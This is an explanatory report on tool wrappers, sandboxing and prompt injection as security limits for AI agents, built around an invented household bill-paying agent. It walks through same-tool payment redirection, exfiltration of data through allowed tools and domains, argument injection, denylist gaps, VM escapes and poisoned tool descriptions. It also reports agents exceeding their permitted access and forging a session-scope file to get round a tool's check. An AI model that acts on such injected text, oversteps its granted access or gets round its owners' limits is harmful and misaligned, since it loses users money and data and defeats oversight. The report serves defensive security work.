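# The limits of tool wrappers as a security boundary for AI agents

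## What is a tool wrapper, and what does it control?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading their results. The tools may reach sensitive systems such as a bank account, a mailbox or a company's servers, so whoever sets up the agent has to decide how much access to give it. The easy choice is a general command line, which lets the agent run any program on the machine. A tool wrapper (or wrapper) is a program that gives the agent narrower access. It exposes a few fixed operations on the sensitive system, holds the system's credentials and checks each call.

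A wrapper limits which operations an agent can call, but it does not ensure that a permitted call is the right one. Hostile text can still steer the agent, and the agent can still misjudge its task. The owner therefore still needs some mix of review, logs, rate limits and careful handling of the data that calls return. How much protection a wrapper gives depends on what the agent can do with the permitted operations.

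### How an agent acts

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The loop starts when the software around the model, called the runtime, sends it the user's request and a list of tools, with a description of the arguments each one takes. The model replies with either an answer or a tool call, which is a request to run one named operation with given arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own". The runtime runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation as text. The model then reads the updated conversation and makes its next call, until the task is complete or the runtime reaches a limit on steps. If a user wants next week's weather in a spreadsheet, one call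 fetches the forecast and a later one writes the file.

Because a separate program carries out every call, that program can check each one without relying on the model to behave well. Pirch and colleagues compare tools to system calls, the fixed requests an ordinary program makes to the operating system to open a file or use the network. In this comparison, the model is like an untrusted user, and the runtime is like the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls what that user may do.

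### From a shell to a wrapper

A shell (a command line) may be listed as one tool among several, but it accepts any command the machine will run. Such a command can read every file open to the agent's user account, start other programs and contact other computers. It can also use what Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, calls ambient authority: passwords and access keys stored in the environment, connections to internal services, and permission to change shared files. Goel gave an agent built on GPT-5.1 five tools, including a shell, and ran each of four scenarios ten times without defences. When the task needed only file reading and writing, the agent overstepped in 40% of runs, typically by using the shell. In the scenario with secrets in the environment, it overstepped in every run. Ten runs of a scenario built to show a risk cannot establish a rate for real deployments,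 but they do show how easily an agent can overstep.

Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. For an agent with an unconfined shell, that includes damage to roughly everything its user account can access.

Narrowing an agent's access can make it worse at its work. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) gave two models the same office tasks through different interfaces. On a benchmark that simulates a software company, agents with only a shell scored 67% to 69%, and agents with only a catalogue of 60 fixed tools scored about 45%. On a second benchmark, of banking, consulting and legal work, the gap was 5 to 7 points. The paper recommends the shell where the operator can isolate whatever it runs, and programs restricted to an approved catalogue where security or compliance rules call for one. The tasks covered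 code, documents and chat with colleagues, so an agent that only tracks spending would probably lose much less by being limited to a short list of commands.

Suppose an agent needs data from a personal-finance service, and someone has already written a command-line client for it. The quick way to provide access is to give the agent a shell and let it install and run the client. A wrapper instead starts only that client, and the agent gets permission to call only the wrapper. The agent can then request balances, transactions or holdings, but it can't open Python or look through the disk.

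The wrapper also decides which arguments to accept, which takes more care than a list of command names suggests. systheno's *Gmail MCP Gateway* describes an email wrapper that lets agents add and remove labels, because Gmail archives a message by removing its inbox label. But Gmail also treats Trash and Spam as labels, so an agent with no delete command could still throw a message away by adding one of them. The wrapper therefore checks every label in every such call. The wrapper's author, and not the model, also sets what happens when a call leaves an option unspecified. For example, systheno's wrapper caps a batch at 100 messages unless its owner changes the setting.

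Session state (the record of who has logged in and to which account) should be stored in a fixed place outside the folders where the agent works. The credentials should come from protected configuration that the agent cannot read. Anthropic's guide to secure deployment describes how this works for custom tools. The agent calls the tool, and a service outside the agent's environment adds the credentials and makes the authenticated request. If the bank requires a one-time login code, the wrapper can leave that step to the owner, so the agent doesn't need to search text messages for codes.

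### A mailbox that cannot send

ClawHub's *Gmail No Send*, an add-on for the OpenClaw agent, is a wrapper whose main feature is that it has no command for sending email. Its six commands are for logging in, searching, reading, creating a draft, updating a draft and archiving. An agent that reaches the mailbox only through this program can write a reply, but a person has to send it.

Only the wrapper's code enforces the restriction. Google grants programs access to Gmail in preset bundles of permissions, and the bundle for drafts is labelled "Manage drafts and send emails". Google offers no bundle for drafts alone. An automated review by ClawHub in May 2026 found that the add-on stores an access token with authority to read, compose and modify mail, so Google would allow anyone holding that token to send mail. If the agent had a second tool that could read the token file and contact Google,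 it could send mail without using the wrapper. The same review objected to the description of the add-on as "read-only", since drafting and archiving both change the mailbox.

The systheno wrapper has an optional read-only mode, which gives the owner a firmer limit but rules out drafts. In this mode the wrapper requests only Google's reading permission, so Google itself rejects every change, whatever the wrapper's code does. In the ordinary mode, which allows drafts, a mistake in the code could let the agent send email. The documentation describes several layers of checks against such a mistake.

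### The household agent

The household agent, an invented example, helps a family track its spending and pay its bills. Its wrapper has four commands. The "transactions" command returns recent entries from the bank account. The "bills" command returns the unpaid bills, with each biller's name and any message the biller wrote. The "pay" command sends money to any payee, up to $500 a call. The "report" command sends an email to any saved contact.

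This wrapper rejects a payment of $600 and an email to a stranger, but it accepts a payment of $480 to a payee the family has never heard of. It also lets the agent call "pay" repeatedly, so the possible damage includes losing the whole balance, $500 at a time, as well as exposing the transaction history to the wrong contact. Outsiders write part of what "bills" returns, so anyone who can send the family an invoice can add text to the model's input.

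### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Computer scientists worked out the reasoning behind wrappers in the 1970s, for shared computers. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, define a "protected subsystem" as a set of programs and data in which only those programs can touch the data, and outsiders can call the programs only at designated entry points. A wrapper is much like this. The paper's first part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, also lists design principles that people still cite for agents. Under least privilege, every program should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses whatever nobody has expressly permitted, as an allowlist does when it permits only the tools, commands,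 arguments or destinations listed.

The household agent only partly satisfies least privilege. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the principle at several levels, including which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, which arguments the agent may pass and how much data comes back. The household agent has only four commands, so its set of tools is small. Its arguments are less restricted, because "pay" limits the amount but not the payee, even though a family might pay the same dozen billers all year.

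Complete mediation raises a harder problem because, as Saltzer and Schroeder note, it depends on a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. The household wrapper can identify the agent as the sender of a request, but not whether the request originated with the family or with a line of text in an invoice.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the classic case of that problem. Around 1977, the timesharing company Tymshare offered its customers a compiler that could write debugging output to a file the customer named. The compiler also had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics and where Tymshare stored its billing records. One customer learned the billing file's name and gave it as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the billing records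 were lost.

Each component had worked as intended. The compiler carried authority from both the customer and the company, and Hardy observes that it had no way to specify which authority to use for a given file. Security engineers took the term "confused deputy" from this story to describe a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on behalf of a person who lacks it. Hardy considered having the compiler check for forbidden file names, but found that each rule either missed a case or blocked legitimate work. His remedy is a "capability", a token that identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A customer without the right to overwrite the billing file would have had no such token to give the compiler.

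The household agent stands where the compiler stood. It pays with the family's authority, and it can take the payee's name from a bill.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection is text that gets an agent to follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when it arrives in something the agent reads, such as a web page or a bill. Riley Goodside showed that text submitted for translation could make GPT-3 drop the translation and do something else, and Willison (2022) then named the problem in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Willison compared it with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form that expects data such as a username. Programmers prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. Willison hoped for a similar separation in language models,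 but in an April 2023 update judged it "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on current architectures.

David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and that nothing in this process inherently separates instructions from data. Developers label the parts of a conversation as coming from the user, a tool or the model itself, and train models to weigh each part accordingly. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether a model's internal activity follows these labels. They trained classifiers on that activity while the model read identical passages under different labels, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied the classifiers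 to a conversation in which every passage was labelled as the user's. Passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning still registered as its reasoning, at 85% on average.

Style mattered more than the label. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where measured confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. This suggests that the household agent could give a biller's message some of the family's authority if the message is phrased like the family's requests.

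David C proposes treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Prompt injection may never have a complete fix, unlike the flaw in Hardy's compiler, which could in principle be repaired. Designers should therefore assume that an attacker could directly use any tool the agent has, and put the limits in ordinary code outside the model.

### What the missing commands prevent

A wrapper is ordinary code of that kind. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) measured what a wrapper gains by leaving something out. Agents looked up hotel data with a credential that covered several hotels, on tasks that concerned only one. In the first version, the tool took the hotel as an argument and checked that the credential covered it. Given a plausible business reason to look at another hotel, agents requested its data in 26 of 41 trials, and the tool served all 26 requests.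 The check worked correctly, because the credential did cover those hotels. The "pay" command has the same weakness. A demand for $480 to a new payee fits the command exactly, so an injection that changes only an argument (a same-tool attack) passes the wrapper's check.

A second version kept the hotel argument and added a rule to the model's instructions. No agent broke the rule in 33 trials, but the failure rate could still be as high as 10%, and the result depends on the model continuing to obey. The third version removed the argument and took the hotel from the session instead. In 56 trials, the tool accepted no call that named another hotel, although at least 24 of the agents tried to reach one.

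In 12 of those 56 trials, the agent still got the other hotel's data. These agents also had a shell, and the experimenters had stored the session's scope in a file that the agents could write to. The agents altered the file or made a new one, then ran the tool again. Baig and colleagues conclude that session state needs cryptographic protection so that an agent cannot forge it. A sandbox, an isolated environment that the operating system or a virtual machine enforces, is used to block other routes around a wrapper.

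The household agent has only its four commands and no shell. A message in a bill might persuade the model to try to change the bank password, sell the family's shares or copy files from the computer. The agent cannot do any of these through the wrapper, because the wrapper has no command for them.

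## Does a wrapper block everything it is meant to block, and what does a sandbox add?

Leaving out a command protects the family only if the four remaining commands do nothing beyond what their author intended. Many wrappers start an existing program, such as a bank's command-line client, and pass it the agent's arguments. Its developers wrote that program for trusted users, and it may have features that the wrapper's author doesn't know about. The program may be able to start other programs, an argument may change what it does, or a file path may lead outside the intended folder.

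### Permitted programs that run other programs

The problem is worst with coding agents. A developer tired of approving every step may let the agent edit files freely and run a few routine commands, such as those that test the code, build it and check its style. Engineers at the software company Formal reviewed the tools they use and found that these permissions often let the agent run anything. A test is a program, so an agent that can edit a test and then run it can run any code. The style checker reads its settings from a file that may contain code. The build command has an option that names a helper program to start. In one common setup the agent needs no commands, because a development server runs each changed file as soon as the agent saves it.

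All of this is intended behavior. The tools are meant to run code a developer supplies, and their makers did not plan for a hostile developer. Each permission also looks harmless alone, and the danger comes from combining file editing with a tool that executes files. Formal's engineers expected a model to use such a workaround less often than it would call a forbidden program directly, but they found no good way to measure the difference. The difference matters less under attack, because injected text can include instructions for the workaround.

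Denylists, which name the forbidden commands, also work badly. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, collected 1,709 denylists from public projects that use coding agents. They worked out which file operations each list was meant to block, had a language model propose other commands with the same effect, and ran the proposals in a sandbox to confirm them. Depending on the operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists meant to block it missed at least one command that performs it. A list would need 217 more entries on average to block file reading completely. The true gaps are probably larger, because the model can't have proposed every command that works.

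A denylist rule matches the text of a command, as Anthropic notes of its own rules, but the harm depends on what the command does when it runs. Even the denylist built into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, left out a standard text-processing utility that can start a shell.

An allowlist is safer than a denylist because it blocks commands its author didn't think of, if the program enforcing it recognises everything that counts as a command. According to *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026), versions of the code editor Cursor before 2.3 let commands built into the shell bypass the allowlist, even when the list was empty.

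### Arguments and paths

A wrapper with fixed operations avoids most of this, but its arguments can create a similar vulnerability. A command-line program usually receives its options and data as one list of words, and it recognises an option by its leading hyphen. If the wrapper copies the agent's text into that list, the program can mistake text that starts with a hyphen for an option. Security engineers call this argument injection. As with prompt injection, data acts as an instruction, but ordinary code can prevent argument injection.

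The security firm Trail of Bits found the flaw in three popular agent products, which it did not name. Its *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* reports that, in each product, a single prompt let the testers run code they chose without the human approval the product was supposed to require. One product filtered the best-known dangerous options, but the testers got around the filter with two permitted commands whose options it did not check, using one to write a file and the other to execute it. Another product had a separate handler for each operation, much like a wrapper, but its search handler passed the agent's search text directly to the search program.

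A wrapper's operation can do more than its name suggests. The wrapper mcp-server-git gives agents a few operations of the version-control program Git. MITRE's *mcp-server-git argument injection* (2025) explains that the wrapper passed arguments to Git unchecked, so an agent could overwrite a file with the operation that compares two versions of a project, which most people would class as read-only. The corrected wrapper rejects any value that starts with a hyphen, then checks that the value refers to something in the project's history before running the command.

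The owner of the same wrapper could restrict it to one repository (a project's folder of code and history), but INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that the wrapper did not check whether later calls stayed inside that folder. An agent could therefore work on any other repository the wrapper could access. The fix fully resolves both the permitted path and the requested path before comparing them, because an unresolved path can appear to lie inside the permitted folder but lead outside it through a symbolic link, a file that points to another location.

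These faults suggest how to write the household wrapper. It should build each command itself and never accept a command string from the agent. It should start the program directly, so that no shell interprets punctuation in the agent's text. It should put the standard separator before any text from the agent, so that the program treats everything after it as data. Arguments should have types, so that "transactions" accepts only two valid dates and "report" accepts only an entry from the contact list. If a command ever takes a file path, the wrapper should resolve the path before checking it.

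Trail of Bits considers these handlers much better than a list of "safe" commands but less safe than a sandbox. One overlooked option is enough to bypass a handler, and common utilities have hundreds of options.

### What a sandbox enforces

A wrapper inspects a call before it runs. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that once the permitted program starts another process, such a check cannot see or control what that process does. A sandbox works at a lower level, where the operating system checks each attempt to open a file or a network connection, whichever process makes it. A process also passes its limits on to every process it starts. If a test file launches a shell, for example, the shell has the same limits as the test.

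NVIDIA's security team says a sandbox must block network connections to unknown destinations, writes outside the agent's working folder, and writes to the agent's configuration files wherever they are. Configuration files need their own rule because an agent that could edit them could name a program for its software to start later, often outside the sandbox.

The sandbox in Claude Code follows this pattern for shell commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, a sandboxed command can write to the working folder and a temporary folder. It can reach the network only through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks the requested hostname against a list of approved domains, which starts empty. Reading is much less restricted, and by default a command can read files that contain credentials.

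The same sandbox does not cover Claude Code's file tools or its MCP servers, which are programs that supply tools to agents through a common standard. Many wrappers are MCP servers, and they run on the user's machine with the user's full access. Turning on the sandbox would therefore not have contained the flaw in the Git wrapper. A sandbox can contain a wrapper's failure only if the wrapper also runs inside it. Anthropic describes ways to isolate the whole agent process, including its tools, in a container or virtual machine.

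The household wrapper needs its own login file, a connection to the bank and a connection to the mail provider. A sandbox around it could block access to everything else. If a crafted argument made the bank client start another program, that program could not read the family's photographs or contact a third website. It could probably still read the bank login, since the wrapper needs it, so the sandbox would only reduce the damage. The agent belongs in a separate sandbox where it can't reach the login. In the hotel experiment, some agents got another hotel's data by altering the file containing the session's scope, and a sandbox that blocked writes to that file would have stopped them.

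### Three isolation designs

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, compares the isolation behind three of the company's products.

In the claude.ai chat service, the model's code runs on Anthropic's servers in a container, an isolated environment that lasts for one session. A component called gVisor stands between the code and the server's kernel and handles system calls itself. The code cannot access the user's files, so it has little to damage but is also limited in what it can do for the user.

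Claude Code has to work on the developer's own machine, so it uses the operating system's sandboxing features. When Anthropic introduced this sandbox, permission prompts fell by 84%, because commands inside the boundary no longer needed individual approval. A process outside the sandbox still decides whether each command has to run inside it. Injected text or a careless click can cause that process to let a command run outside the sandbox, so the design depends on the user being able to read shell commands.

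Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, used a virtual machine with its own kernel, file system and processes. By Anthropic's account, the machine could see only the folders that the user connected and the agent's settings folder, and credentials stayed in the host computer's password store. At first the agent ran inside the virtual machine, so no outside process had the authority to grant an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working. Anthropic then moved the agent out, so that only the code it executes runs inside.

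| Design | Product | What a compromised agent could damage | Overhead | What the user has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral container | claude.ai | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Starting a container | No commands |
| Operating-system sandbox | Claude Code | The local working folder | Very little | Shell commands |
| Virtual machine | Claude Cowork | The connected folders | Starting a full virtual machine | No commands |

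### Which parts failed

Anthropic reports that the standard components held in all three products, and that the failures occurred in code it had written around them, such as a network proxy that let files out through an approved domain. It says this is because attackers have tested the standard components for years, while few people have tested a new proxy. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, the company also received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let an attacker's code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a downloaded project's settings file contained a command, which Claude Code ran at startup before asking whether the user trusted the folder.

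A home-made wrapper is custom code too, so the finding is a good reason to keep the wrapper short and put well-tested isolation around it, rather than rely on the wrapper alone.

Events since May have weakened the claim that standard components withstand attacks. In July 2026, researchers at the company Accomplish AI escaped Cowork's virtual machine and read files across the host Mac. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM*, they combined a flaw in the Linux kernel with a shared folder that exposed the whole host to anyone with full control inside the virtual machine. The fault lay partly in a standard component and partly in how Anthropic had configured the sharing. The next version of Cowork ran in the cloud by default.

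A month later, *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, had escaped three times from the kind of virtual machine Dinaburg normally used for sandboxing. He updated the software after each of the first two escapes, and the third relied partly on previously unreported flaws. He had told the model to break out, so the test measures what such a model can do and gives little evidence of how often an agent would try. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) notes that Firecracker, a deliberately minimal virtual machine, gave some containment, and recommends a small attack surface and fast patching.

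Network filters have also kept failing. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports a flaw in the filter of Vercel Sandbox, a widely used commercial product. The flaw could let an agent send data outside the approved networks.

All of these attacks require an agent that can run its own code inside the sandbox. The household agent can't do that while its wrapper works as intended. If an owner uses both, the wrapper therefore also helps protect the sandbox by withholding the tools an agent would need to attack it.

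### The pasted prompt

In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, file and network limits were the only defence left. A researcher on the company's internal attack team emailed an employee and asked for help running a prompt in Claude Code. The prompt read like routine setup instructions, but one step was to read the employee's cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs of the prompt. All the runs used the same prompt, so the result is not a general success rate for attacks of this kind, but this prompt clearly worked reliably.

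Defences that look for injected text compare what the agent reads with what the user wants. Here the user had supplied the instruction, so there was no mismatch to detect. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. Removing the commands would have been impractical, because a coding agent has to read files and often needs the network. Limits on file access would have kept the credentials out of reach, and limits on network access would have blocked the connection to the attacker's address, regardless of who gave the instruction or why.

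The sandbox's protection depends on its settings, though. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read credential files unless the owner forbids it, and in manual mode it usually asks the user when a command tries to reach a new domain. An employee who had just agreed to run the prompt might well have approved the connection too. Under the stricter setting, the sandbox refuses unlisted domains without asking.

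### Permitted traffic

A network limit restricts where an agent can send data, but usually not which data it can send. Claude Code's proxy checks the hostname and by default does not decrypt the connection, so it can't detect a stolen file being sent to an allowed site. Anthropic warns that any setup that allows outgoing connections "can still leak data the agent can read", and that approving a broad domain such as github.com can make such a leak possible.

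The household agent's sandbox has to include the bank and the mail provider on its approved list. It therefore lets through a $480 payment to an unknown payee, which uses the same connection to the bank as the electricity bill payment. It also lets through a transaction history sent to the wrong contact through the family's usual mail provider.

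## What can injected text make an agent do with only its allowed tools?

If the household wrapper correctly enforces all its limits, an attacker who gets text in front of the agent can cause only calls that the wrapper would also accept from the family. Those calls are still enough to lose the family money and expose its accounts.

### A new account on an old bill

The family asks the agent to pay this month's bills. The agent calls "bills" and finds a $210 bill in the name of the family's plumber. An attacker sent it, with a message that the firm has changed banks. If the agent acts on the message, it uses "pay" to send the $210 to the attacker's account.

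This is a same-tool attack, in which only the payee is wrong, so the wrapper has no reason to refuse.

An attacker can redirect a payment without writing an instruction, by sending a false notice that a biller has changed banks. Real billers sometimes send such notices, so a person paying the bills might be fooled too. A filter that looks for commands addressed to the model would miss the message, which is one reason some defences instead check where a tool call's arguments came from.

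*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a similar situation in a simulated bank used to test agents. One task asks the agent to pay a bill from a text file. One of the attacker's goals is to have the agent send as much money as possible to an account the attacker controls.

### A permitted read, then a permitted send

The family uses "transactions" and "report" every week. Neither is dangerous alone, but together they can send the family's bank history to someone outside the household. An attacker might write on a bill that the family is due a refund and that the biller needs the last three months of transactions to process it. If the biller's address is among the saved contacts, the wrapper accepts both the read and the email, because it checks each call separately and neither breaks a rule.

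In 2025, injected text could make an agent leak private data using only the operations in GitHub's official wrapper for its code-hosting service. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that the wrapper let an agent read issues on public projects, read the owner's private projects, and open pull requests. An issue is a problem report, which a stranger can file. A pull request is a proposed change, and on a public project anybody can see it. An attacker could therefore file an issue containing instructions, and an agent that followed them would copy private material into a public pull request.

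### The lethal trifecta

Willison named the underlying pattern the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025. An agent has the trifecta if it can access private data, is exposed to content that an attacker could have written, and can communicate with the outside. An attacker can then use the content to make the agent fetch the data and send it out. Besides emailing the data, the agent can put it in the web address of an image or link, which sends the data out when the image loads or the user clicks the link.

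An owner can apply the test without knowing any particular attack, because it concerns the combination of tools. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such a theft since 2023, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the Copilot flaw, EchoLeak, needed no action from the user. Vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. No vendor can do that for tools that users combine themselves, and Willison advises those users to avoid the combination entirely.

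The household agent can read private data, since "transactions" returns the family's bank history. It also reads text written by outsiders in "bills", and probably in "transactions" too, because a person who sends money can often attach a short reference. A stranger could then get text to the agent by sending the family one cent.

Of the three parts, only outward communication is restricted. The "report" command can't email a stranger, but a family's contacts may include a former tenant or a builder it is in dispute with, and an attacker may have taken over an honest contact's mailbox. The "pay" command also leaks a little information, because the recipient learns the amount, and an agent could choose an amount that encodes a few digits of other data. So the household agent has all three parts, though outward communication would be harder for an attacker to exploit.

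The simplest fix is to let "report" send email only to the family's own addresses. That would stop the bank history from leaving by email, but it would not stop the payment to the false plumber. The trifecta describes data theft, but stealing money requires only that the agent read an attacker's text and be able to make payments. An owner who checked only for the trifecta could therefore approve a wrapper that still lets the agent pay fraudulent bills.

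It is also easy to define untrusted content too narrowly, because messages between trusted colleagues can contain an attack. After the February 2026 exercise in which an employee pasted an attacker's prompt into Claude Code, Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt in the company's internal Slack to discuss it. Somebody then pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so the staff added a unique marker to the thread to detect whether an agent picked up the prompt.

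### Files that left through an approved domain

In another case, an outside party reported to Anthropic that files could leave Claude Cowork through api.anthropic.com. Anthropic had allowed that domain in Cowork's network filter because the product cannot work without calling Anthropic's service.

The attack began with a malicious file in the folder that the user had connected. The file contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key, a kind of password for programs. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the attacker's key to upload them to Anthropic's file-storage service. The filter allowed the upload because the destination was on the list, and the files arrived in the attacker's Anthropic account.

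Every isolation mechanism had worked as designed. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but it now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant", because approving a domain also approves every function an agent can reach through it. In this case, one of those functions was uploading files to any customer's account.

Anthropic still allows the domain because the product needs it, but added a second proxy inside the virtual machine to inspect traffic to its service. This proxy passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that would let the agent have Anthropic's servers fetch material on its behalf. The check has to run inside the machine because the servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer.

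The same reasoning applies to a wrapper's commands. An agent allowed to call "pay" can pay any account the bank can reach, much as an agent allowed to contact Anthropic's service could upload to any account there. In both cases the designer approved the service without restricting which accounts the agent could send to. Anthropic's repair set the account in advance, and the equivalent for the household agent would be a fixed list of payees.

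### Advice that needs no call

Sometimes an attacker only needs the agent to give a wrong answer. The family might ask which of its three bills is most urgent, or whether the plumber's maintenance contract is a good deal. A message on one of the bills pushes the agent towards the answer that suits the biller. The agent calls "bills", as it would have anyway, and then replies, so the wrapper has no further call to check.

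Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a hotel recommendation when one hotel's listing contains text that makes the model always choose it. They point out that this attack would work even against much stricter designs, in which a planning model never sees the outside text and sends each step to an isolated model. The attacker only needs to change the result of one step, without taking over the plan.

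The wrapper's $500 limit gives no protection here, because a family that trusts the advice and signs the contract pays from its own banking app, where the wrapper's rules don't apply. Tests can also miss this kind of attack. AgentDojo's check for whether an attack succeeded is based on the state of the simulated accounts and mailboxes afterwards, and a biased recommendation may leave all of them unchanged.

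### Text that waits

On Monday the family asks only for a summary of its spending, and a careful runtime might withhold "pay" for that task. An attacker can plan for this by injecting text that tells the agent to use the new account the next time it pays the plumber. If the family continues the same conversation on Friday and asks the agent to pay its bills, the injected text is still in the model's context and "pay" is available again. Debenedetti and colleagues warned in 2024 that an injection could tell an agent to wait in this way, but they did not test this.

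Many agents now keep information from one conversation to the next, so starting a new conversation for every task may not clear injected text. Anthropic lists stored memories, project instructions, connected folders and the state files of long-running agents as places where an injection could survive. The agent would then reload the injection every time it started.

The household agent has no memory of its own, but a message injected into an unpaid bill persists. The "bills" command returns it every time the agent checks, until somebody pays or removes the bill. The attacker therefore gets a new attempt at each check without sending anything more.

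### A tool's own description

The model reads the descriptions of its tools before it makes any call. The household wrapper's author wrote the descriptions of its four commands, so an outsider can't inject text through them. A third-party tool comes with a description written by someone else, which could contain injected text.

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Subverting Tool Arguments*, studied an attacker who can change a tool's description but not its code or its list of arguments. In their example, a user asks for a summary of a project report, but the altered description leads the agent to open a file containing a secret key, using the same file-reading tool it would have used for the report. They note that an attacker could redirect money by altering the recipient of a payment tool in the same way. On one benchmark, their method got the agent to run the chosen tool with the attacker's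 argument in 95.32% of cases on average, and the five detectors they tried did not lower that figure. The altered descriptions were short, at about 70 tokens.

That success rate is far higher than the rates for text hidden in documents, but the attacker also starts from a much better position because the attack requires the agent to have the attacker's tool installed. Hiding tools until the task needs them wouldn't help if the task needs the poisoned one.

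The household agent is safe from this as long as it has only its four commands. If the family adds a budgeting tool from a public directory, the model will read that tool's description in the same context as all its information about "pay". Checking the tool once may not be enough. Anthropic points out that an owner can read the code of a locally installed tool and keep it at that version, but the operator of a remote tool can change it at any time after the owner has approved it.

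### Hiding the tools a task doesn't need

AgentDojo provided an early measure of how much protection a tighter choice of tools can give. Its 2024 version simulated an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote 97 tasks for the agent and a set of goals for the attacker, and combined them into 629 attack cases. They measured the attack success rate, the share of cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

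The main attack was a planted message claiming that the agent had to do something else before its original task. It succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases when the attacker knew the names of the user and the model. The success rate was 92% in the Slack tasks, where attackers controlled much of what the tools returned. It was zero for a goal that required two unrelated actions, booking the most expensive hotel in Paris and emailing out the user's personal information.

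In one defence, the model chose the tools it needed for the task before reading any outside data, and the runtime withheld the rest. This filter cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o to 7.5%. It worked because many tasks, such as summarising emails, only required reading, while the attacker needed to write or send something.

The filter fails when the agent can't plan its tools in advance because the result of one call determines the next. It also fails when the tools needed for the task are enough for the attack, which was true of 17% of the cases. If all the attacks that succeeded despite the filter were among that 17%, they worked in about 44% of those cases, close to the rate with no defence. The filter seems to have stopped attacks almost only when they needed a tool that the task didn't.

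When asked to pay the bills, the household agent needs the "bills" and "pay" tools. The filter would remove "transactions" and "report", which would prevent the theft of the bank history but not the $210 payment to the false plumber.

### How often current models comply

GPT-4o is an old model, and its successors are much harder to hijack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested agents in AgentDojo again with an automated attacker, a language model that drafts an injection and revises it based on the agent's response. The attacker succeeded 45.2% of the time against a small open model and about 5% of the time against GPT-5. Attacks tuned on small open models did not carry over to GPT-5. A serious attacker therefore has to tune attacks on the model the victim uses, which is not much of an obstacle when anyone can buy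 access to it.

Anthropic reported that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, and about 5% to 6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and adapted to earlier failures. According to TechFeed, Anthropic then dropped this test because its models were close to the best possible score. The replacement, which it developed with Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes, uses 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. On this test, single attempts succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5. Because the two tests use different attacks, the higher rate for Opus 5 than for Opus 4.7 doesn't show that Opus 5 is weaker.

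Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) states that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in the card. It also warns that the model is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

The setting can matter more than the model version. Injections succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, VentureBeat reports, and Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced that to 2.09%. In a web browser, the rate was about 31% before safeguards. Attackers failed against its successor, Opus 5, in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. But The Decoder also notes that OpenAI had conceded the previous December that prompt injection may never have a complete solution.

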